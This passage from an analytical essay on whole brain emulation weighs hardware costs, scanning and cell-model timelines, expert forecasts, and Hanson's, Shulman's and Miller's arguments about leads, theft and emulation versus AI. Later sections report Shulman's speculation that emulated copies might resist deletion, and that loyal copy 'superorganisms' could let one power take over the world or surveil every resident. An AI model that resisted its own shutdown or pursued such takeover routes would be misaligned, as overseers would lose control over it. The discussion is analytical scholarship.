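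The last input also affects how much warning people get. If hardware is the obstacle, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and anyone can see that human emulation needs only bigger computers. If neuroscience is the obstacle, a breakthrough could come after decades in which most people had dismissed the field. If scanning is the obstacle, there may be plenty of hardware but only a few scanned brains, so most emulations would be copies of the same few people. The power this might give the first group to succeed also depends on other things, such as how easily rivals could catch up.

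### Updating the inputs

#### Hardware

Twelve of the model's thirty years for starting research have passed, and the hardware estimate is now more concrete. With the savings described earlier, an emulation needs about 20,000 H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, they rent for $40,000 an hour. Renting them for three years, a rough substitute for buying them, would cost $1.05 billion, almost exactly the top of Sandberg's budget range. One month would cost $29 million. Sandberg counts arrival from the first time a project can run one emulation, so the hardware may already be good enough for a well-funded project.

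This conclusion depends on untested shortcuts. If event-driven updating fails and every synapse must be updated constantly, the rent is $0.8–2 million an hour, and a billion dollars covers three to seven weeks.

It also depends on a less demanding brain model than Sandberg assumed. His central case, level 5, would need about 150 million H100s even if they ran at their theoretical peak. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses a forecast that the world will have 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Renting 150 million for three years would cost about $7.8 trillion, so the price would have to halve 13 times to reach $1 billion. At the recent growth rate of peak calculating speed, that would take 16 years, until about 2043. Level 6 would take until the mid-2050s.

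Hardware could therefore still come last if emulation requires simulating a lot of chemistry or if communication between chips is the obstacle. But if the model in the 2025 report is detailed enough, Sandberg's exponential version gives much too late a date for hardware.

#### Scans

In the model, the scanning timeline starts when laboratories move from small exploratory scans to industrial scanning of whole brains. In 2014 Sandberg listed the European Union's Human Brain Project among the signs that this shift was coming. The project ended in 2023. One expert surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) cited a branch of it as an example of past projects that failed to meet their ambitious goals.

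American work on mouse brains looks more like the industrial start that Sandberg had in mind. According to Schons, the National Institutes of Health launched a programme in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The programme also aims to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. Nobody has a comparable programme for the human brain.

If industrial work on human brains hasn't started yet, and every remaining year up to 2044 is equally likely to be the starting year, the average starting date is 2035. Adding Sandberg's 12 years of scanning work gives a scan in about 2047. The only new information in this calculation is that work didn't start in the earlier possible years.

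#### Cell models

Researchers can set a model's parameters by recording the activity of living neurons, but they cannot yet record a whole human brain. According to Schons, the best optical methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take 17.2 trillion measurements, 860,000 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. If that growth continued at the same rate, a complete recording would be possible for a mouse in about 2050 and for a human in the mid-2070s.

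Even those dates are probably too early for a direct approach, because light penetrates only a short way into brain tissue and more electrodes do more damage. Zanichelli and colleagues expect wiring diagrams of ever larger brains to become feasible while recordings of single cells in the same brains stay limited for the foreseeable future. Researchers would then have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. Schons calls this approach speculative but surprisingly underexplored, and thinks a series of studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data it needs.

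Learning and memory are even further behind. According to the memo, nobody has tried to work out the full rules for how even one type of neuron changes over time. Few people are available to try. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

#### Which input now looks last?

The memo does not settle whether scanning or cell models would come last. Cell models seem more likely, because extra money speeds up work on them less reliably than work on scanning.

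However, the inputs are less independent than they are in Sandberg's model. A scan that misses an important protein is useless, and nobody can repeat it on the same person because scanning destroys the brain. A sensible funder would therefore wait until the cell models had worked in mice before paying billions for a human scan. The scan would then be finished last, even though the cell models had caused most of the delay.

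That order would give people more warning than the sudden neuroscience breakthrough that Sandberg describes. They would first see a convincing mouse emulation, then a large and visible scanning project. The overshoot could still be large, because computers would have been improving all along.

### How long until a million dollars runs one emulation?

At today's rent, $1 million pays for 25 hours of emulation on 20,000 chips. If the same $1 million had to cover three years, as it would for someone buying hardware that lasted that long, an emulation could cost no more than $38 an hour. The price therefore has to fall about a thousandfold, or halve ten times. The overshoot will be below one if emulation arrives before the price has fallen that far, and above one if it arrives later.

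How long this takes depends on which part of the hardware limits the emulation. The table is based on the growth rates for hardware performance given earlier and on a guess that they will carry over fully into prices.

| Chips needed today | Three years' rent | Years if calculating speed is the limit | Memory size | Speed of reading memory | Links between chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
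| 10,000 | $0.5 billion | 11 | 20 | 27 | 37 |
| 20,000 | $1.05 billion | 13 | 22 | 30 | 41 |
| 40,000 | $2.1 billion | 14 | 24 | 33 | 45 |

If event-driven updating works, the memory-size column is the most relevant, and it puts the crossing point at about 2049. Doubling or halving the number of chips moves that date by only two years. The choice of column matters much more, since the crossing wouldn't come until the late 2060s if the links between chips were the limit.

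On the memory-size trend, the overshoot would be about 0.75 for an emulation that arrived in 2048, above 100 in 2064 (Sandberg's median year), and about 18,000 in 2080. But if links between chips were the limit, it would be only about 0.5 in 2064, so a late arrival doesn't guarantee a large overshoot.

These sums assume that enough chips are for sale. If each emulation needs 20,000 chips, the 40 million chips forecast for the end of 2026 could run only 2,000 emulations, even if they were used for nothing else.

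### What people in the field expect

Schons thinks researchers could accurately emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, between 2029 and 2034. If that works, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and the first human emulation by the late 2040s. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay the first human emulation until the late 2090s.

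Schons bases the first step on dozens of conversations with experts and guesses informed by technological trends. The date for human emulation also depends on scanning getting cheaper, because he budgets less for the whole emulation than he estimates the first human wiring diagram would cost at current equipment prices.

His first human emulation would be generic, so his date is too early for the skilled, copyable workers in Hanson's models. The memo also takes Schons to mean a brain that can't change its own synapses. That seems to be a misreading, because Schons lists changes in wiring among the requirements for any viable emulation.

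Neuroscientists outside the field give much later dates. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them in 2024, including some memory specialists, for *What are memories made of* (2025). The median dates for a successful emulation were 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The median participant gave only about a 40% chance that the structure of a preserved brain contains enough information for an emulation, even in theory.

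The survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gives some reason to expect cell models to be difficult. About 70% of participants agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in which neurons connect and how strongly. But a majority said that to read out a memory, a scan would have to show the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, not just a wiring diagram.

Only about 8% of the people invited to the survey took part, and 230 of the 312 participants finished it. Knowing how memory works also doesn't make someone good at predicting a technology a century ahead. Schons knows the engineering better, but people tend to be optimistic about projects they work on.

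Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts when anyone would create a "digital mind", which they defined as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2050, but that covers every kind of system. When asked which kind would come first, the experts gave a median of 50% to machine learning and 15% to brain simulation, with 20% for no digital mind ever. The 15% is only about which comes first, so it gives no date for emulation. If a machine-learning system became the first digital mind in 2030, emulation could still arrive in 2048 or 2125.

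| Source | What the date refers to | Central date | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandberg | Human emulation, if feasible | 2064 | Computer price data, with guesses for everything else |
| Schons | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, if all goes well | Interviews and technological trends |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Human emulation | 2125 | Opinions of neuroscientists |
| Caviola and Saad | Any digital mind | 2050 | Opinions of 67 experts in several fields |

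All of these dates could be too late if AI speeds up the research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends now centre on the 2030s for AI that can do most economically valuable work (AGI). Schons expects AI to help a great deal with some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply through the whole process. Dozens of steps must be done in sequence, tissue takes time to prepare, and many laboratory skills take years of practice. The memo's author agrees about the years before AGI but thinks that AGI could finish the remaining work within a few years.

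Progress in emulating small animals will test these forecasts long before 2064. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or fish by 2034, while the median neuroscientist doesn't expect even a worm emulation until 2045. If a fly emulation learns and behaves like a real fly by the mid-2030s, the neuroscientists' dates will look much too late. If researchers still can't emulate a worm in 2040, a human emulation in the late 2040s will seem very unlikely. Researchers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as success, but Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the field still has no standard way to judge an emulation.

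## Would the change be sudden, and could one group take the lead?

The team that ran the first human emulation would want to stay ahead, and its rivals would want to copy it. In late 2008 Hanson argued about this contest online with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, though their main topic was whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Several are about emulation, including guest posts by Carl Shulman, later a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and the economist James Miller.

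### The race to the first emulation

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson argues that an emulation that costs more than a human worker has little direct value, but the exclusive right to make one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. He thinks society would gain from a trillion-dollar project with a 1% chance of success, which implies that success is worth at least $100 trillion to society. But investors would keep only a small fraction of that, and he doubts that anyone who controls a trillion dollars would believe the pitch. Once a 1% chance costs less than $1 billion, he expects dozens of groups to try. If 30 groups each have an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 26%.

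Most projects would fail within a decade, because few investors put up with losses for longer. Eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, and investors would pour money into the field. Hanson can't think of many ways to emulate a brain, so he expects rivals to have similar projects under way already. He concludes that the leader would be no more than about a year ahead.

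The leader would then try to make its emulation cheaper to run by trying shortcuts in the software and checking that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expects several orders of magnitude of easy savings, then slow progress through many small improvements. When the running cost fell well below the wages in some profession, the leader could start selling, and it could charge just under the human wage until a second seller arrived. It would be tempted to sell early for the revenue, even though selling makes leaks more likely. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product.

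Hanson still expects great inequality. The leader might earn trillions, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But he thinks a lead becomes overwhelming only when others can't imitate it. Chimpanzees couldn't copy human innovations, while other people could copy farming and industry. In an earlier post, he says leads are also larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when firms buy inputs from one another, share standards or own stakes in each other.

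Miller, in *Billion Dollar Bots*, expects the race to start while emulations are still far too expensive to employ. A group with $300 million would rent spare computing capacity for a thousand hours instead of buying a computer, which he guesses would give it the use of about $3 billion of hardware. That might be enough to prove the technology works, even if the emulation ran at a tenth of human speed. The builders would accept a loss in return for fame. Everyone would then expect falling hardware prices to make emulations cheap, and governments would spend trillions to get them first.

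Miller's scenario fits today's cost estimates quite well. At $40,000 an hour, $300 million pays for 7,500 hours, or about ten months of one emulation at human speed. If the running cost then fell as fast as memory size grows, it would take around 17 years to reach $200 an hour. That would give rivals plenty of time to catch up, so who leads when emulations become cheap may matter more than who runs the first one.

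### Copied researchers

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman argues that once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the leading project can copy its own best engineers, who already know its design. It can also run one copy at high speed while it learns a new field, then duplicate it many times. Skilled people are then no longer scarce, so the project's progress depends on how much hardware it has.

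He describes this with three quantities. Let s be the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years already spent on improving emulations. Let h be the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Better knowledge makes emulations more efficient, so e depends on s, and

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman argues that steady doubling would require a specific relationship between e and s for each value of h. Improvement would become very slow with much less hardware, and explosive with ten times more.

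This overstates what hardware does in the equation. Since h multiplies the whole right-hand side, ten times as much hardware makes the same events happen in a tenth of the time. Whether improvement accelerates or dwindles depends on e(s). If efficiency is proportional to knowledge, both double at a steady pace. If efficiency rises more slowly than knowledge, the percentage gains shrink, and if it rises faster, they grow.

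Take a case with diminishing returns, in which knowledge has to quadruple for efficiency to double. If the project begins with N copies and s₀ researcher-years of knowledge, then

efficiency after t years = starting efficiency × (1 + N × t / (2 × s₀))

With N much larger than s₀, the early gains are very fast even though returns diminish. With N much smaller, almost nothing happens.

Hanson answered that Shulman had made a basic economic mistake, because a firm that uses a copy for its own research gives up the rent it could have earned. If an emulated engineer costs $5 an hour to run but rents for $39, using it for internal research costs the firm $39 an hour, about as much as a rival pays for a human engineer. Yudkowsky replied that the leader gets its researchers at wholesale prices while everyone else pays retail.

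Who is right depends on how many copies the leader can run. If it has only a few, each can find a customer at about $39, as Hanson says. If it can run millions, it has to cut its price to find work for more of them. In the earlier example of a firm that owns the only good scans, the best price was $7.50. Selling one more hour would bring in only about $5, because the firm would have to lower its price on all the other hours too. An hour of its own research therefore costs it about $5 in lost revenue, while a rival pays $7.50. The advantage is larger if the firm keeps its engineers off the market for a while, as Shulman expects.

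Miller also objected that a rival with inferior emulations but good prospects could raise all the money it needed from investors, so the leader would gain no financial advantage from its profits. Shulman replied that this works only if lenders trust the courts to enforce their contracts and governments don't seize the technology.

He thinks governments would seize it. A state could nationalise the project and give it a large share of the country's server farms. A firm that avoided notice could sell songs, books and computer games online without revealing who had made them, or secretly ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for server time. Hanson thought Shulman and Miller were assuming that everyone would behave as if in a total war. He sees emulation as one more way to lower costs, which firms and countries would adopt for profit.

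### Hardware that is already waiting

Shulman's argument depends on a lot of hardware being available when emulations become cheap. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from the common forecast that computers as powerful as a brain will become cheap within a few decades, that someone will write the software within two decades after that, and that human-level AI will arrive before 2060. The doubtful step is from hardware to software.

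Sandberg summarised their conference talk in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He writes that since 1970 hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without any comparable gain in machine intelligence. He suggests that software depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must do one after another, so ten thousand researchers probably can't do in one year what a thousand can do in ten.

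If the software comes early, the first human-level AI will need nearly the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have no hardware to spare for copies, and the supply of new machines will limit growth at first. If the software comes late, computers will have kept improving, and the makers can run many copies or very fast ones almost immediately. AI Impacts calls this a hardware overhang. Salamon (2011) likewise argues that when software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run the first AIs far faster than human thought. Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for a change that is both late and smooth.

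He also applies this to emulation, with neuroscience in place of software. The overshoot in his 2014 model measures the size of the overhang.

"Late" has to mean late compared with the hardware, because an emulation could arrive in 2080 with no spare computing power if chips had stopped getting cheaper decades earlier. Sandberg's remark about ten thousand researchers also weakens Shulman's case. If progress comes in steps that have to follow one another, a million copies at human speed may not finish them much faster than a thousand people, so a very sudden change requires copies that are fast as well as numerous.

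### One case with little spare hardware, and one with a lot

The disagreement is mostly about how long the leader stays ahead, how large the overshoot is, how fast the copies run, how easily rivals can steal the method, and how long factories take to build more hardware.

Suppose a thousand engineers have worked for ten years, so the project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge. Suppose also that returns diminish as in the formula above and that the leader is one year ahead.

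The 2026 estimate that an emulation needs 20,000 H100 chips illustrates the low-overshoot case. If the world has 40 million such chips at the end of 2026, as forecast, 1% of its AI computing could run 20 emulations. A year later, the same share could run 50 if the number of chips reaches 100 million. The first 20 emulations would use 400,000 chips, which rent for $7 billion a year. For the same money, the project could hire 17,500 human engineers at $200 an hour.

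In the high-overshoot case, suppose $1 million of hardware can run a thousand emulations. A leader who buys $1 billion of hardware can then run a million copies, each for about four cents an hour over three years. If the price of running an emulation falls in line with the growth in memory size, this overshoot is possible from about 2071.

| | Low overshoot | High overshoot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emulations per $1 million of hardware | 0.001 | 1,000 |
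| Copies the leader runs | 20 | 1 million |
| Gain in efficiency after one month | 0.01% | 5-fold |
| After one year at human speed | 0.1% | 51-fold |
| After one year at five times human speed | 0.5% | 251-fold |
| Hardware a thief needs for one copy | About $1 billion | $1,000 |

In the low case, the thousand human engineers would raise efficiency by about 5% over the same year, so the copies make little difference. Even with all 40 million chips, the leader could run only 2,000 copies, which would raise efficiency by 10% at human speed and 50% at five times that speed. Hanson's slow race describes this case much better than Shulman's explosion does.

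In the high case, the leader doubles its efficiency in about a week, so it does have the advantage Shulman describes. The 51-fold gain is probably too high, because the formula sets no limit on how far engineers can simplify a brain model. The estimate of 20,000 chips already includes savings of 20-fold to 50-fold, so developers may have used up some of Hanson's "several orders of magnitude" before the first emulation runs.

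The need to run experiments slows progress in both emulation and AI. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a similar feedback loop for AI, with research labour proportional to the quality of the software, but adds a fixed amount of computing for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a shortage of such computing as one of the strongest objections to a rapid takeoff. Emulations face this problem directly, because testing a shortcut means running an altered emulation. If there are only enough chips to run twenty emulations, each one used for a test leaves one fewer to do research.

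A million copies could run thousands of tests at once, but each test would still take time. If developers need to watch an altered emulation for a month of its own experience to be sure it stays sane, they can complete only 12 rounds of tests a year at human speed, or 60 at five times human speed.

#### Speed

In a comment on Hanson's post, Shulman asked what would happen if copies could study for a hundred years in eight hours. They would have to run at about 110,000 times human speed. The detailed brain model updates every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, so at that speed the hardware would have less than a nanosecond for each update. Light travels only 27 centimetres in that time, so a signal could not cross a building filled with 20,000 chips between updates.

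A programmer could relax this limit somewhat, because signals in a brain also take time to travel, so not every message has to arrive by the next update. But even at 100 times human speed, each update could take only one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to go between two chips in a network and back. Adding chips doesn't help, because they have to exchange messages too. More compact hardware could make the 2026 estimate of one to five times human speed outdated, but Shulman's example would need a completely different kind of machine.

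#### Theft and the length of the lead

The 20,000 chips hold 1.6 petabytes in total, so a thief would need about fifteen days to copy a whole emulation over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, and someone might notice in that time. The cell models and programming shortcuts would fit in a far smaller file, which is all a rival would need to steal if it had already scanned someone's brain.

A large overshoot makes the lead more valuable but easier to lose. In the low case, a thief still needs about $1 billion of hardware for each copy. In the high case, a thief with one stolen emulation and $1 billion can run a million copies as soon as the hardware is set up. The leader would still have any discoveries it had made since the theft, but if a month of them had made it five times as efficient, the rival could match it by spending five times as much on hardware. A large firm or a government could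 raise that $5 billion, which supports Miller's point about capital markets.

How long it takes to build hardware matters mainly in the low case, where each additional copy needs 20,000 chips. If the forecast is right, the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.5-fold in 2027, so a leader that kept its 1% share could go from 20 copies to 50. In the high case, the leader can buy what it needs from existing stock.

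The length of the lead, which Hanson guesses would be one year, should also depend on which input is ready last. If it is hardware, a rival with half the leader's budget has to borrow the difference or wait for the price to halve, which takes 2.2 years on the memory-size trend. If it is the scan, a rival with half as many microscopes takes twice as long. If it is the cell models, rivals with a scan and computers ready could catch up within weeks of a leak, because they lack only the knowledge.

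The cell models are also the input most likely to leave a large overshoot, so a lead may be hard to keep when it is worth most. Secrecy can work for a time, though. Shulman pointed out that the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany but not from the Soviet Union, because many of the nuclear scientists sympathised with communism.

### Would the copies accept eviction?

All this assumes that the copies do what the leader wants. In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, Shulman asks whether even Hanson's competitive economy could rely on that. He imagines millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, working on a Google server farm. When a new programming language comes into use, copies of another programmer, Bob, can do the work for less. The Alices earn only enough to pay for their hardware, so Google switches them off when they lose the work. The Alices all know this in advance, and millions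 of other emulations can expect the same to happen to them soon.

Shulman doubts that the copies would accept deletion without resisting. They would greatly outnumber the owners of capital (the earlier wage example had 511 copies for every human worker), and some would work as soldiers. He concludes that the owners would probably lose their property unless they could count on copies to accept their own deletion. But if owners can have that much control, a government or firm could also use obedient copies to take over the world.

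The argument leaves out a middle possibility, that emulations might accept the law on eviction but refuse to fight a war of conquest. Tenants usually obey a court order to leave their homes, but they wouldn't fight a war for their landlord. The comparison is imperfect, because eviction doesn't normally kill tenants and no landlord today evicts a million people who think alike on the same day.

### Groups of copies that act as one

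*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how such obedience might arise without anyone forcing it on the copies. Shulman's "superorganism" is a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

1. **Some people would accept deletion.** More than a third of philosophers in a 2009 survey accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive if a machine destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought you die. Someone who holds the first view may not mind deletion if a similar copy continues. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts death in battle.
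2. **Deletion makes a group more productive.** The group saves a worker in her best state, rested and focused. For each short job it starts a fresh copy from that state, then deletes the copy and gives its hardware to the next. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. The group can also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the others.
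3. **Deletion makes copies easier to trust.** The group can test copies of one member exhaustively, with staged temptations and direct inspection of the software. It then starts new copies from the saved state and deletes them before experience changes their loyalties.
4. **Competition favours these groups.** When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage is enough to outbid everyone else for it.

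If short-lived copies do three times as much work per hour of computing, for instance, a group of them can charge $1.67 for work that costs ordinary copies $5. The ordinary copies then can't pay their rent. The group also has less trouble with piracy, because its members won't make extra copies for their own profit.

Shulman expects countries to face the same pressure. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them, and might also be less willing to fight. Suppose either of two countries can destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Emulations who care about their own survival would face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism could replace its lost members by building new hardware.

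The example leaves out what happens during the rebuilding. Growing from 10% back to full size takes 3.3 doublings, or more than three years if factories can double hardware every year. A third country that stayed out of the war could grow tenfold in that time. Emulations who fear death could also keep backups abroad, which would bring their view of the risk closer to the superorganism's.

#### Hanson's reply

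Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that large groups rarely share values closely. Members of a team or firm tend to share values more than members of a nation do, and evolution has likewise aligned the parts of a body more closely than the members of a species. He doubts that shared values always lead to good coordination, or that coordination requires them. He also thinks that keeping the values of many separate copies aligned could be expensive.

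He has a more specific objection to frequent deletion. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge their minds. If every new copy comes from one saved state, that state has to suit all the jobs on average, so specialists will do each job better. Very strong loyalty might also make workers less mentally agile.

Hanson thinks ordinary contracts provide most of the gains of a superorganism. Before it is copied, an emulation can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can't pay for itself. His plumber, who splits into a thousand copies every morning, gets much of the benefit of short-lived workers without belonging to a superorganism. Agreeing in advance also answers the eviction problem, but only if the Alices still accept the deal when the time comes.

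Hanson's account seems more plausible for ordinary business. Firms might use many short-lived copies of the same specialist, but a tax lawyer and a plumber have no obvious reason to belong to one organism. Shulman's argument is stronger for police, inspectors and soldiers, because their loyalty may matter more than specialised skill. They could give a government unusual power even if the rest of the economy ran on contracts.

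#### From many groups to one

Shulman thinks these trusted copies could help form a "singleton", a single authority able to enforce its decisions everywhere. Two rival powers could set up inspection teams with copies from both sides. The teams would send only short, public messages, and each side would regularly restore its inspectors from saved states, so neither could use the inspections for spying. Other powers could join until the arrangement covered the world.

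Emulations might want this to escape a competition that only those willing to make risky changes to their own minds would survive. The same methods could protect a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. Shulman imagines that one trusted copy might watch every other resident.

At $40,000 an hour, assigning a guard to each of 50 million people would cost $2 trillion an hour. At $5 an hour, it would still cost $2.2 trillion a year. With the high overshoot in the table, the hardware would cost about $17 billion a year, which many governments could afford.

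## Would emulation come before AI built from scratch?

Hanson has long argued that emulation will come before AI built from scratch, but most forecasters now expect the opposite. The order matters because a lead in emulation is worth trillions only if there is demand for emulated workers. If AI built from scratch can already do an engineer's job for less, few people will pay to copy an engineer, and a year's lead over rivals in emulation won't be profitable.

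### Hanson's case for emulation

In Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview for Scientific American, Hanson compares emulation to porting software. To move an old program to a new computer, a programmer can either watch what the program does and write a new one that behaves the same way, or make the new computer imitate the old one and run the original code. Imitating the old computer requires detailed knowledge of its parts, but not an understanding of why the program works. Likewise, engineers could copy a brain without a theory of intelligence.

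Hanson gave a broader reason when he bet Joshua Fox on which would come first. Bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes are full of details that have adapted to one another over a long time. Adapting such a system usually takes much less work than building a new one. Hanson thinks the human mind is one of the most intricate of these systems, and the world economy has adapted to human minds in turn. So he expects machines that inherit all this detail to beat machines whose designers have to reinvent it. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he adds that there are no "five magic equations" for making machines smart at everything.

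This makes emulation the likely winner only if building AI from scratch is very slow. Hanson's evidence for that was an informal survey.

### How far had AI come in twenty years?

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson describes asking AI researchers he met at conferences and talks between 2012 and 2017 how far their own subfield had come in the last twenty years. They answered with a percentage of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. He also asked whether progress had sped up. He asked about each subfield as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, to stop people from picking whatever had gone well.

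These are most of the answers. The last column assumes that progress continues at the same rate.

| Year | Expert | Subfield | Distance covered | Change of pace | Years left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | | 80 |
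| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
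| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | | Over 3,980 |

When Hanson asked AI researchers how far their subfield had come toward human-level ability in the past 20 years, the typical answer was 5–10%. At the 5% rate, a subfield would need another 380 years. Hanson told io9 that machines would need two to four centuries to match people in most areas of AI. If so, emulation could take a hundred years and still come before AI built from scratch.

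The survey was a weak basis for such a long forecast. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counts only about 15 experts. It also points out that AGI might arrive when a few subfields reach human level, or might depend on subfields that don't exist yet. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that Hanson may have happened to ask people in slow subfields, or that people may have tended to agree with him, since he asked in conversation and their answers matched his own view. But it also suggests, in his favour, that researchers may be too optimistic when asked directly for a date.

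The experts didn't seem to agree on what "human level" meant. Rossi thought constraint reasoning had come 10% of the way to human level. Boi Faltings and Kautz, who answered for the closely related field of constraint satisfaction, said their field had been at or past human level twenty years earlier.

The answers about pace also changed over time. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) says in its summary that only one expert had seen progress speed up, but the table on the same page lists four. Three of them answered after mid-2015, and no one else commented on pace after that date. By 2016, Hanson's own survey contained some evidence that progress was no longer steady.

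### Testing the survey against later AI

At the 2012 conference where Hanson began asking, the demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true, and 7.9% both relevant and worth mentioning. By 2026, Claude could write most of the appendices to the memo that supplied the cost estimates above, with only a few mistakes in its chains of calculation.

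METR measures progress by how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released 29 months later. If "human level" means a task of 10,000 minutes, about a month of working time, GPT-5 had covered 2% of the distance, and Hanson's method would put human level another 112 years away.

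But the task length had doubled about every five months. At that rate, it would reach 10,000 minutes in 27 months. This kind of growth is hard to see in a percentage of the remaining distance, because the last few doublings cover nearly all of that distance.

For March 2026, seven months after GPT-5, Hanson's straight-line method predicts tasks of about 4.4 hours, and steady doubling predicts 9.6 hours. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it tested that month. METR has since lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, and it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, but neither caveat is enough to reconcile its estimate with the straight-line forecast.

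METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable enough to replace an employee. The results are also weak evidence about robotic grasping, Dollar's subfield. But for language and much desk work, Hanson's "two to four centuries" looks far too long.

Hanson may still have been right that a useful mind needs an enormous amount of inherited detail. Language models get much of that detail from human writing, so their designers didn't have to reinvent it or copy it from a brain. He seems to have underestimated how much human knowledge engineers could extract from text.

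### The bets, and Hanson's later position

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has a bet with Hanson on whether emulations will come before AGI built from scratch. Barnett put the question to forecasters on the website Metaculus in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In autumn 2024, 71 of them collectively gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

Hanson's bet with Fox is at even odds, and Hanson published its terms:

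- **When it ends:** at the first moment when artificial general intelligence of human level or higher controls more computing power than ordinary humans do. Human brains count towards the total.
- **Who wins:** Hanson, if emulations or AI closely based on them control more of that power than other AI does. Otherwise Fox wins.
- **Close cases:** the judges ask whether the winning AI is more like an emulation of the cell connections in one particular brain, or more like the general algorithms in AI journals of the time.
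- **Stake:** whatever $3,000 invested on the day of the bet in funds like the S&P 500 is worth at the end.
- **Cancellation:** the bet is void if its terms no longer make much sense.

A language model is much closer to the general algorithms, even though it learns from people. But even if AGI arrived tomorrow, Fox might have to wait until the mid-2030s to collect on the bet. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, eight billion brains do 8 × 10²⁴. The 40 million H100-equivalents forecast for the end of 2026 can do about 2.7 × 10²¹, which is 3,000 times less. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold every year, it would take almost nine years to catch up.

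Hanson's later argument depends less on which comes first. In *The Age of Em* he gave his analysis at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future. He has since raised that to 80%, but for a claim that doesn't require emulation to come first. He argues that machines have been outcompeting people partly because computers keep improving and brains don't. Emulations would run on the same improving computers, so they could win back many jobs from other software. He thinks much of his analysis would still apply even if emulations earned only 10% of world income. In 2026 he was still presenting the scenario, in a talk on *The Age of Em* at an event run by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies.

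The newer argument is harder to test against today's AI. It assumes that AI will improve through many separate tools rather than one system that can do nearly everything, and large language models have made that less plausible. But people may keep a lot of work even after AGI. Sixteen forecasters on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the U.S.’s employment to population* (2024) gave a median of 47.6%, so there might still be jobs for emulations to compete for. However, Hanson's claim starts to apply when an emulation costs as little as the median human worker, and current cost estimates are more than a thousand times too high.

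### Can emulation match the price of AI?

An investor who wants labour doesn't care whether it comes from an emulated brain or a trained AI. Cannell (2023) concludes in *WBE*, a talk at a Foresight Institute workshop, that emulation must cost no more in total than AGI, or the investor will buy AGI instead. He calls this the economic parity challenge.

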